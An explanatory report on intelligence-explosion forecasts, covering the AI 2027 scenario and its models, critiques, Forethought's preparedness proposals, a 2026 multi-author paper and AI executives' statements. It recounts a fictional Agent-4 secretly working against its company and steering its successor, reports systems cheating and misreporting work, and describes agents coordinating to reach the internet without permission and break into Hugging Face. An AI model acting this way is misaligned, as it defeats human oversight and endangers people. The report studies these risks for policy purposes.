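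The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends. From 2027 they had to guess how much AI-driven research would change those trends, and they thought progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. At the slowest pace, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031.

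### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, so that each can help build the next. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. This figure accounts for the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

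Like Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up, the multiplier covers only algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5.5 times as fast. The multiplier also measures speed relative to unaided people, so a high one can't last if the discoveries run out. A company with a multiplier of 100 would take about five weeks to reach the limits of an approach that unaided people would reach in ten years.

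| Date in the story | System | Workforce | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Assistants to human staff | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | A team of AIs under each researcher | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 250,000 copies | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 50 |
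| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 copies | 250 |

The last multiplier comes from a supplement to the scenario, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), and the others from the story itself.

Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human engineers at setting up and running experiments, but only as good as a scientist in OpenBrain's bottom quarter at deciding which experiments are worth running. AI 2027 calls the second skill "research taste", and much of the later acceleration depends on it.

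Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help make the two advances behind Agent-3. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers, which carry far more information than words but which people cannot read. The other is a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain gives a model extra time on a problem, or runs many copies at once, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach such answers quickly, and repeats the process with that model. AlphaGo learned this way. The method has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. One of the scenario's larger assumptions is that models have also become good judges of work with no clear right answer. Without that ability, the loop might produce models that are superb at programming but have mediocre research taste.

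By June, OpenBrain is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Without its human staff, OpenBrain's research would slow by half, but the AI has already tested many of their ideas weeks earlier. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. The gap between Agent-5 and the best human researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and a typical OpenBrain scientist.

Little of this acceleration comes from the number of copies. Between March and September, the number of copies grows by half and their speed by two thirds, so total labour grows 2.5 times, but the multiplier rises from 4 to 50. Most of the rise must therefore come from better research taste. Aschenbrenner relied much more on numbers, with 100 million automated researchers speeding up algorithmic progress tenfold, while OpenBrain gets the same speed-up from 250,000.

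### The two endings

Each system is harder for people to check than the last. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

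In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the government. The American and Chinese systems later agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down, and people stay in control.

AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, then added a second, more hopeful ending. The group approves of the decision to slow down in the second ending but does not endorse many of the other choices made there. It promised policy recommendations in later work, and its "Plan A" followed in 2026.

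### Why 200,000 copies bring only a fourfold speed-up

Agent-3's 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That equals 1.5 million top coders working at normal speed, in a company that had about 3,000 employees a year earlier. But only coding is fully automated in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding becomes about 100 times faster, while researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

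They estimate the overall speed-up by asking how a company with almost free coding could use its chips better. These are their guesses:

| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving all the chips to the most urgent project, then switching | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
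| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these give about 5.8, which they round down to 5. The scenario uses 4.

Multiplying guesses like this probably gives too high a figure, because the effects overlap. A company that has already eliminated wasted runs gains less from making its runs smaller. In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to AI that automates all of a researcher's work, got a multiplier of 417, decided that it "feels too high" and adopted 25 instead. They also cite a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. When asked directly, the employees expected overall progress to be about 5 times faster, but their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to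 about 14. If the figure for coding is inflated in the same proportion, the true multiplier is about 2.

The figure of 25 has two derivations. The first starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast with the same chips. Based on informal polls, AI 2027 guesses that the lack of chips would hold them to 22% of their potential, which gives a multiplier of about 7. The derivation multiplies this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halves it because copies think alike, which gives 26. The second derivation starts with the survey's direct answer of 5. It doubles this, because the survey asked about overall progress and not only algorithms, and multiplies by the same 2.5, which gives about 24.

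Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results were so close. This is less surprising given that both results include the factor of 2.5 from their survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Turning years of work into months

The supplement divides the explosion into four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for each human researcher on 5% of its chips.
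- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of a researcher's work, including the choice of what to study.
- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher.
- Superintelligence is a similar advantage over the best professionals at every intellectual task.

Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 are the first three. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more chips. They then work out how much faster AI would get there. Their median estimates are:

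| Milestone | Multiplier | Years for people alone to reach the next | Date in the model | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

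The second step would need 19 years of human work. At a constant multiplier of 25, it would take about nine months (19 × 12 ÷ 25). The model instead raises the multiplier smoothly from 25 to 250 as the systems improve, so the first half of the work takes about 2.7 months and the second half less than one, for a total of about three and a half months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by assuming that it takes ten years of human research to reach an AI as good as the median OpenBrain researcher, and five more to match the best. Those five years increase total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so they increase total effort by half twice more, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 already spent leaves about 19. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years of human research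 for the next gap, which would take about eleven months to close.

The model is much more sensitive to the multipliers. If a shortage of chips for experiments kept the multiplier from ever rising above 10, the second and third steps would take 1.9 and 9.5 years, and the takeoff would last more than a decade instead of about one year. The dispute over the compute bottleneck therefore matters as much to this model as to Aschenbrenner's argument.

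The ranges around the medians are also very wide. AI 2027 gives an 80% range for the third step of 2.4 years to a million years of human work. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected the first two steps together to take about a year and a half, compared with about seven months in AI 2027's model.

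The estimates imply returns to research (r) of about 4, far above the 1.2 that Kokotajlo and Lifland report from Tom Davidson's more recent work. They explain that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute it takes to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland also count new abilities that the older methods might never have reached with any amount of compute, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for a billion years without matching the best chess programs. The point is reasonable, but such gains are hard to measure, and they acknowledge that their disagreement with Davidson is mainly about intuitions.

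### How the model dates the first superhuman coder

The takeoff model assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. In a second supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic tried to estimate when one would arrive. Their first method extends METR's measurements of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland and Jurkovic required 80% success instead. By that standard, the best public model at the time had a time horizon of 15 minutes, which they estimated was doubling every 4.5 months.

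Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten working years on METR's tasks, which is a little over 16 doublings away. At a steady pace, those would take about six years. But he and Jurkovic gave 45% and 40% probability, respectively, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which would cut the total to about three years. Jurkovic set the requirement at six weeks of work, so his forecast required only ten doublings. The model also speeds up research as AI improves, which shortens all these times.

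The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added time for everything the test leaves out, such as very large codebases and projects without clear feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch's add up to about 75. These were the median dates for a superhuman coder in April 2025:

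| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | |
| RE-Bench method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's own median when the team began writing. The date did not come from either method; the team developed the detailed models alongside the story and used them mostly to check it. But the models mattered a great deal to how people received the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credited the supplements with turning the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

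### The dispute over the curve

Some critics object that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as other technologies have. The most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code and argued in June 2025 that the timelines model had little support from either theory or data. The computational physicist who wrote it under the name titotal had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading. Its website had almost a million visitors within weeks, and US vice president JD Vance was among its readers.

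Critics mainly objected to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still in 2026. A forecast should depend more than that on how capable AI is today.

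The 10% was a guess, but the original model included no uncertainty about it. titotal showed how much such choices matter by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that many curves fit the data but defended the accelerating one. METR measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. For AI to reach that point, the curve must eventually rise faster than any steady doubling. The response also argued that the planning skills needed for a one-year project carry over to a two-year project better than the skills for a one-minute task do to a two-minute one. The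 group now thought it should have given the accelerating curve more than a 45% chance.

This is a good argument that the curve will bend upwards at some point if AI becomes better than people at everything. But it doesn't support starting the bend at 15 minutes, or assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before rather than 2% less. At 2%, Lifland's 16 doublings would take more than five years, almost as long as they would at a steady pace.

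### Errors and corrections

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The authors traced much of the mismatch to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, one typical run should have had a multiplier of 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing it moved the median date back by about nine months.

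Another criticism concerned RE-Bench. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past scores, which predicts that AI will match the best people in 2026. The simulation never used that curve; the forecasters entered their own date ranges instead. titotal first called the write-up false, then withdrew the word because the supplement did list the ranges, but still thought the presentation misleading. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the estimates, and the forecasters accepted that they had connected the parts of this method badly.

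A widely shared graph of the scenario's predicted time horizons had a similar problem. It did not come from the model, and its caption described each doubling as 15% easier rather than 10%. Lifland compared it with real runs of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it was not representative. This mattered because Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted new models on the graph as weak evidence for the forecast. The group replaced the graph on the website in December 2025.

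AI Futures Project paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Their corrections, along with a few changes by the group itself, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group calls such revisions normal in a young field and notes that 30% is still substantial. Both points are fair, but the changes nearly doubled the expected wait, from 28 months to 55, without any new evidence about AI.

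The two sides also disagree about what such a model is for. titotal argued that people should not make important decisions on the basis of a model with so little support. The authors replied that everyone already acts on some view of the future. Someone who spends years and a lot of money on law school, for example, is betting that AI will not soon transform legal work. The authors think a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the forum LessWrong, praises titotal's technical work but finds the wider conclusions overconfident.

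AI 2027 is right that refusing to estimate a date does not avoid the problem. But a model can add false precision to an intuition that people would otherwise distrust, and this one probably did for many readers. The model's most useful output was its wide range of dates, which the story could not show.

### The authors' dates, then and since

The year in AI 2027's title was the authors' mode, the single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took it as their central estimate. According to titotal, none of the authors had 2027 as a median. Their medians were later because AGI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much earlier than 2027.

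Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing and had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared. Zvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* mistakenly places that change after publication, which makes the team seem to have retreated sooner than it did. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario he helped write.

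In December 2025 the group replaced both supplements with a single model that covers the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then the intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Added to the April 2025 medians, that would mean roughly 2030 to 2033. Much of the change comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The bug had inflated those estimates in the old model.

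Some news articles treated the new model as a sharp change of mind. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI had shifted gradually. To reduce the confusion, they changed the model's website to show results for Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's.

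## What did research institutes say should be done to prepare?

Several research institutes asked what governments and companies could usefully do before an intelligence explosion without knowing when it might begin, which was what the dispute over AI 2027 was mostly about. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave the broadest answer in March 2025, a month before AI 2027 came out. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) objected to the common view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. On that view, people either fail and lose control for good, or succeed and let superintelligence solve their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that many of those other problems would arrive before superintelligence could help, or would need decisions years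 in advance.

### A century of progress in a decade

They forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. This does not depend on recursive self-improvement. It starts from how quickly the supply of AI labour was already growing in early 2025:

| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4.5 times |
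| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 times |
| Efficiency of running a trained model | about 10 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times |

Multiplying the last two rows gives 25, so each year companies could run about 25 times as many AI workers of a given ability as the year before, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI labour is growing more than 500 times faster.

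The comparison leaves out how much research AI does now, but at that rate the starting level matters little. Even if AI did only 1% as much research as people, it would match them 17 months later. A bigger problem is that extra copies help only if they can do research at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that good scores on short, well-defined tasks do not settle whether they can. They think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within two decades, and could do so in well under one.

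In their conservative scenario, training runs then stop growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year with no software feedback loop, and computing power for running models only doubles each year. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that fitting a century's progress into a decade would take about 600-fold growth. A rough check gives about 500-fold. At 4% a year, human research effort grows about 50-fold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes ten times as many people. If researchers duplicated one another's work so much that ten times the output took a hundred times the people, the requirement would rise to at least 5,000-fold, still far below ten-million-fold.

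Research also needs laboratories, machines and clinical trials, which would not increase along with the amount of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, but that is a guess. If an experiment takes five years, adding researchers will not finish it in one. They also reply that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while drug trials remained slow. Their overall figure may therefore hold, but many of the dangers they describe, such as new weapons, need progress in fields that depend on physical work.

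They expect robots to remove much of this limit eventually. Once machines could build factories, chips and more robots without human labour, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. They call this an industrial explosion and expect it to start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

### The century after 1925, ten times faster

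To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

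The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. To picture the mismatch another way, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining a century with all the same inventions in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A missile crisis in an accelerated decade might still last two weeks, because diplomats and governments largely set its pace. But crises would come closer together, leaving less time to learn from one before the next. Governments had 17 years between the first atomic bomb and the Cuban missile crisis to get used to nuclear weapons, and at ten times the speed they would have had less than two years.

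### What cannot wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that could change the course of civilisation, depending on how people handle them. Loss of control to AI is one, but they discuss it only briefly because other writers have already covered it. Many of the rest concern what people might do with obedient AI. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, whereas an automated army could be built never to refuse. Drones the size of a large beetle could carry explosives or poison, and one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.

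Other challenges sound more remote. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy output, so the first country or company to build industry in space could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. Legislatures might have to decide whether AI systems have rights while nobody knows which, if any, are conscious. If every copy of an AI system could vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would decide elections.

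MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some preparation until an aligned superintelligence can advise on it. They see little point in people searching for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and they expect nanotechnology to come late enough for most preparation for it to wait. Other work has to start earlier, because a group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence that others had planned to consult. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn the subject before they have to make decisions about it.

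Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so both have a reason to promise now to share. Once one of them has won, it will no longer have that reason and could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard and hope that AI can help.

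Their proposals include these:

- Governments should spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one group can monopolise advanced AI.
- Civil servants in sensitive jobs should get access to the best models and training in how to use them.
- Companies should settle in advance how an AI behaves when, for example, a president's order may conflict with the constitution.
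- AI researchers should agree to refuse work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, while their labour is still needed.
- Everyone should agree on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.
- Diplomats should restrict claims to resources in space before anyone is able to seize them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier might make it gentler, because faster work on algorithms now would leave fewer gains for automated researchers to find all at once. But an earlier start would leave less time for the treaties and training that they say must begin years in advance.

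### Software, chips and factories

What to prepare for also depends on which feedback loops drive the explosion. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or controls robots that build more chips and chip factories. They expect AI to automate these loops in that order, with each one adding to those before it.

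| | Software explosion | AI-technology explosion | Full-stack explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI improves | Software | Software and chip design | Software, chip design and chip production |
| Longest delay | About 3 months to train a new model | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | Years to build chip factories |
| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
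| Room for growth in effective compute | 13 OOMs | 6 more OOMs | 5 more OOMs, or 14 with solar power from space |
| Who would gain power | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the US | Also the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also countries with strong industry, such as China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are conditional on full automation of the work in question and exclude the effects of regulation and war. The last percentage is high because robots that can build everything they need can double their output by doubling their number, and any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling faster. Software progress isn't guaranteed to accelerate in the same way, because good ideas may run out faster than AI improves.

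A full-stack explosion would be the most likely kind and the slowest, and it would spread power most widely. It needs mines, factories and power stations that foreign governments can see, and many countries could refuse to take part. A software explosion could happen inside a few data centres without visible new construction. If it stalled, better chips or more factories could still set off an explosion years later, so preparing only for a sudden one would not be enough. A software explosion would still leave the least time to react. For that case, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* recommends watching for early signs and putting technical safeguards in place before AI research becomes fully automated.

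Early signs of an intelligence explosion may be hard to interpret. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for AI company staff, officials, academics and others. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to highly automated research or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that this justified preparing now. The report warns above all of strategic surprise, in which research speeds up enormously in secret inside a company and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems begin to act in the world.

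The research institutes want more data on AI research, but they doubt that data alone will settle the disagreement over an intelligence explosion, because each side has its own assumptions about how research works. If AI took over nearly all coding, for example, one side might conclude that a feedback loop was starting, while the other might expect the remaining human tasks to become a bottleneck.

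### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a more urgent warning. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy, and the researchers wrote in a personal capacity. Their involvement gave the idea more standing in the field than it had ever had. However, the paper does not independently confirm Forethought's work, because Tom Davidson was one of the 22.

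In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) begin with AI companies' reports that AI now writes most of their code. They tentatively extrapolate from METR's time horizons that AI might complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They also note that current systems sometimes cheat, misreport their work and fail at debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do.

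Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce much as Aschenbrenner did. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models in one set of AI research tests produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. Like Aschenbrenner, they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

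Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, picked out the paper's most striking figure for readers of Axios: a year's progress might come in a matter of weeks. The calculation has four steps:

1. After full automation, research labour grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, because better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers.
2. More labour speeds up progress, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Past data give average strengths of 1.40 for the first effect and 1.01 for the second. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times faster, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.
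3. At present, better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months.
4. Nine doublings, each shorter than the last, take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The calculation overstates the speed of progress by ignoring shortages of chips or data. It also understates it by starting from today's pace, with no initial jump when millions of automated researchers join a few thousand people. The result depends heavily on 0.39, a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the difference were half as large, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months, and if it were negative, progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues report that for two of the three research areas behind the average, the 90% range for returns to research (r) extends below 1, where progress fades. As with Aschenbrenner's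 estimate, the figure for r is probably too high, because companies were also adding chips in those years.

Chan and colleagues have thinner evidence on other obstacles. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, though models can practise on problems where a computer checks the answer. In a theoretical model, fast enough automation can overcome the tasks that remain hard to automate, but there are no good data on which tasks those will be. There is also no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, and that AI's effect on research has not yet reached the level needed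 to start one but is probably getting close.

They expect the same explosion to bring cures sooner and to create three dangers. One is that threats could grow faster than defences, above all in biology. Citing work by the think tank RAND, they point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

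The second danger they describe is that of losing control of AI as people do less of the research and understand less of it. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, for the point that nobody can yet rely on AI to oversee other AI. They also describe a recent incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on a security test, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The third danger is that a modest lead in AI could become decisive, which might tempt a rival state to attack first.

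### What the 22 researchers recommend

Chan and colleagues first want governments to know what is happening inside AI companies. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a model could speed up research before outsiders know it exists. They suggest requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, what part AI plays in major decisions and what goes wrong. Companies would also report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would allow better estimates of r. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants.

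The second group of recommendations would give governments ways to slow or redirect an explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, require companies to run some automated research on networks cut off from the internet, or prepare to pause particular work in a data centre. They could also limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a summary of the paper, calls a "speed limit". Internationally, the paper recommends developing ways to verify agreements on the pace of progress, sharing more information about incidents, and holding war games. It also recommends that states say in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

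The last group of proposals is about coping with the results. Governments would prepare emergency plans for mass unemployment, conflict or loss of control, fund medical defences, and learn to use AI safely in their own work. Citizens and civil society groups would get their own AI tools to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

Most of these are options for policymakers to consider, and the paper gives few thresholds. It does not set a speed limit or say how to measure speed. Reporting is the most developed proposal and the easiest to defend, since it would supply the missing data that Chan and colleagues need to narrow their estimates.

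### Preparing for something that may not happen

Naam (2026) gave a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* If the sceptics are right, governments could spend years planning for an event that never comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most preparation costs little and that nobody can buy home insurance after a fire has started. This is a good defence of reporting rules, emergency plans and training for officials, but a poor one of a speed limit, which would delay useful discoveries whether or not an explosion was coming.

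Chan and colleagues propose that governments design the more burdensome measures now and use them only when the evidence justifies it. That requires a recognisable trigger, and they admit that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. Their model shows why timing would be difficult. After ten and a half months, progress would be only a little over twice as fast as at the start, which might look like an unusually good year. Less than seven months later, it would be more than ten times as fast. A government that waited for clear proof and then took a year to pass a law would be too late.

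Preparation can also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with a badly designed power to slow research could use it to hold back every company except its favourite. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar problem in merging all AGI work into one project, as Aschenbrenner expected the US government to do. One project would have less reason to cut corners on safety, but whoever controlled it would have far more power.

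Another objection is that planning for an explosion treats it as inevitable. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), published on the Future of Life Institute's website, stressed that people do not have to cross the threshold. Neither Forethought nor the 22 researchers deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast assumes no agreement to slow down, and Chan and colleagues want ways to verify one to be ready before they are needed.

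## What have AI company leaders said about AI that builds AI?

Twenty-two researchers, writing in a personal capacity, urged governments in September 2026 to prepare for an intelligence explosion. By then, several heads of AI companies were giving similar warnings in their official roles. In 2024 those leaders had written mostly about what powerful AI might do for medicine and the economy, but by 2026 some were asking for limits on how quickly AI could improve AI.

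AI company leaders have stated goals, made forecasts, described the present and issued warnings, and these commit them to very different things. A company can miss a goal, and a forecast can turn out wrong. A description of the present is already true or false, though outsiders rarely have the data to check it. A warning commits the speaker to little unless it comes with a promise to act, and such promises were rare before late 2026.

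| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | OpenAI: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 |
| Forecast | Jack Clark, Anthropic: at least a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 |
| Warning | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI |
| Description | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: AI systems have begun to improve themselves, slowly |
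| Promise | Anthropic: no use of a new leading model to improve later ones for its first 14 days |

### From benefits to dated goals

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined AI equivalent to a country of geniuses in a data centre and thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But he rejected a singularity in which AI improves itself and transforms the world within days, because experiments, clinical trials and laws take time. His forecast relied on many capable AI systems doing science and did not need a feedback loop in AI research.

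By January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without people. He wrote this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which he presented as a companion to his earlier essay on AI's benefits. The new essay is about the risks on the way to those benefits.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also shortened his forecasts. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI and thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years). In February 2026, at a summit in India, he said early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them, according to Outlook Business. The data-centre forecast is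 about total capacity, so it could come true through the number of copies running, without any one system being cleverer than a good scientist.

Altman's best-known statement on self-improvement is his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the takeoff had started, and that using AI to speed up AI research was already a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He distinguished this from an AI that rewrites its own code without people. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era* quotes his view that the least likely part of the work was already done.

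The Washington Times (2025) picked three forecasts from the essay: agents doing real cognitive work in 2025, systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026, and perhaps robots doing physical tasks by 2027. The forecast about novel insights has come true. In 2026 OpenAI told officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

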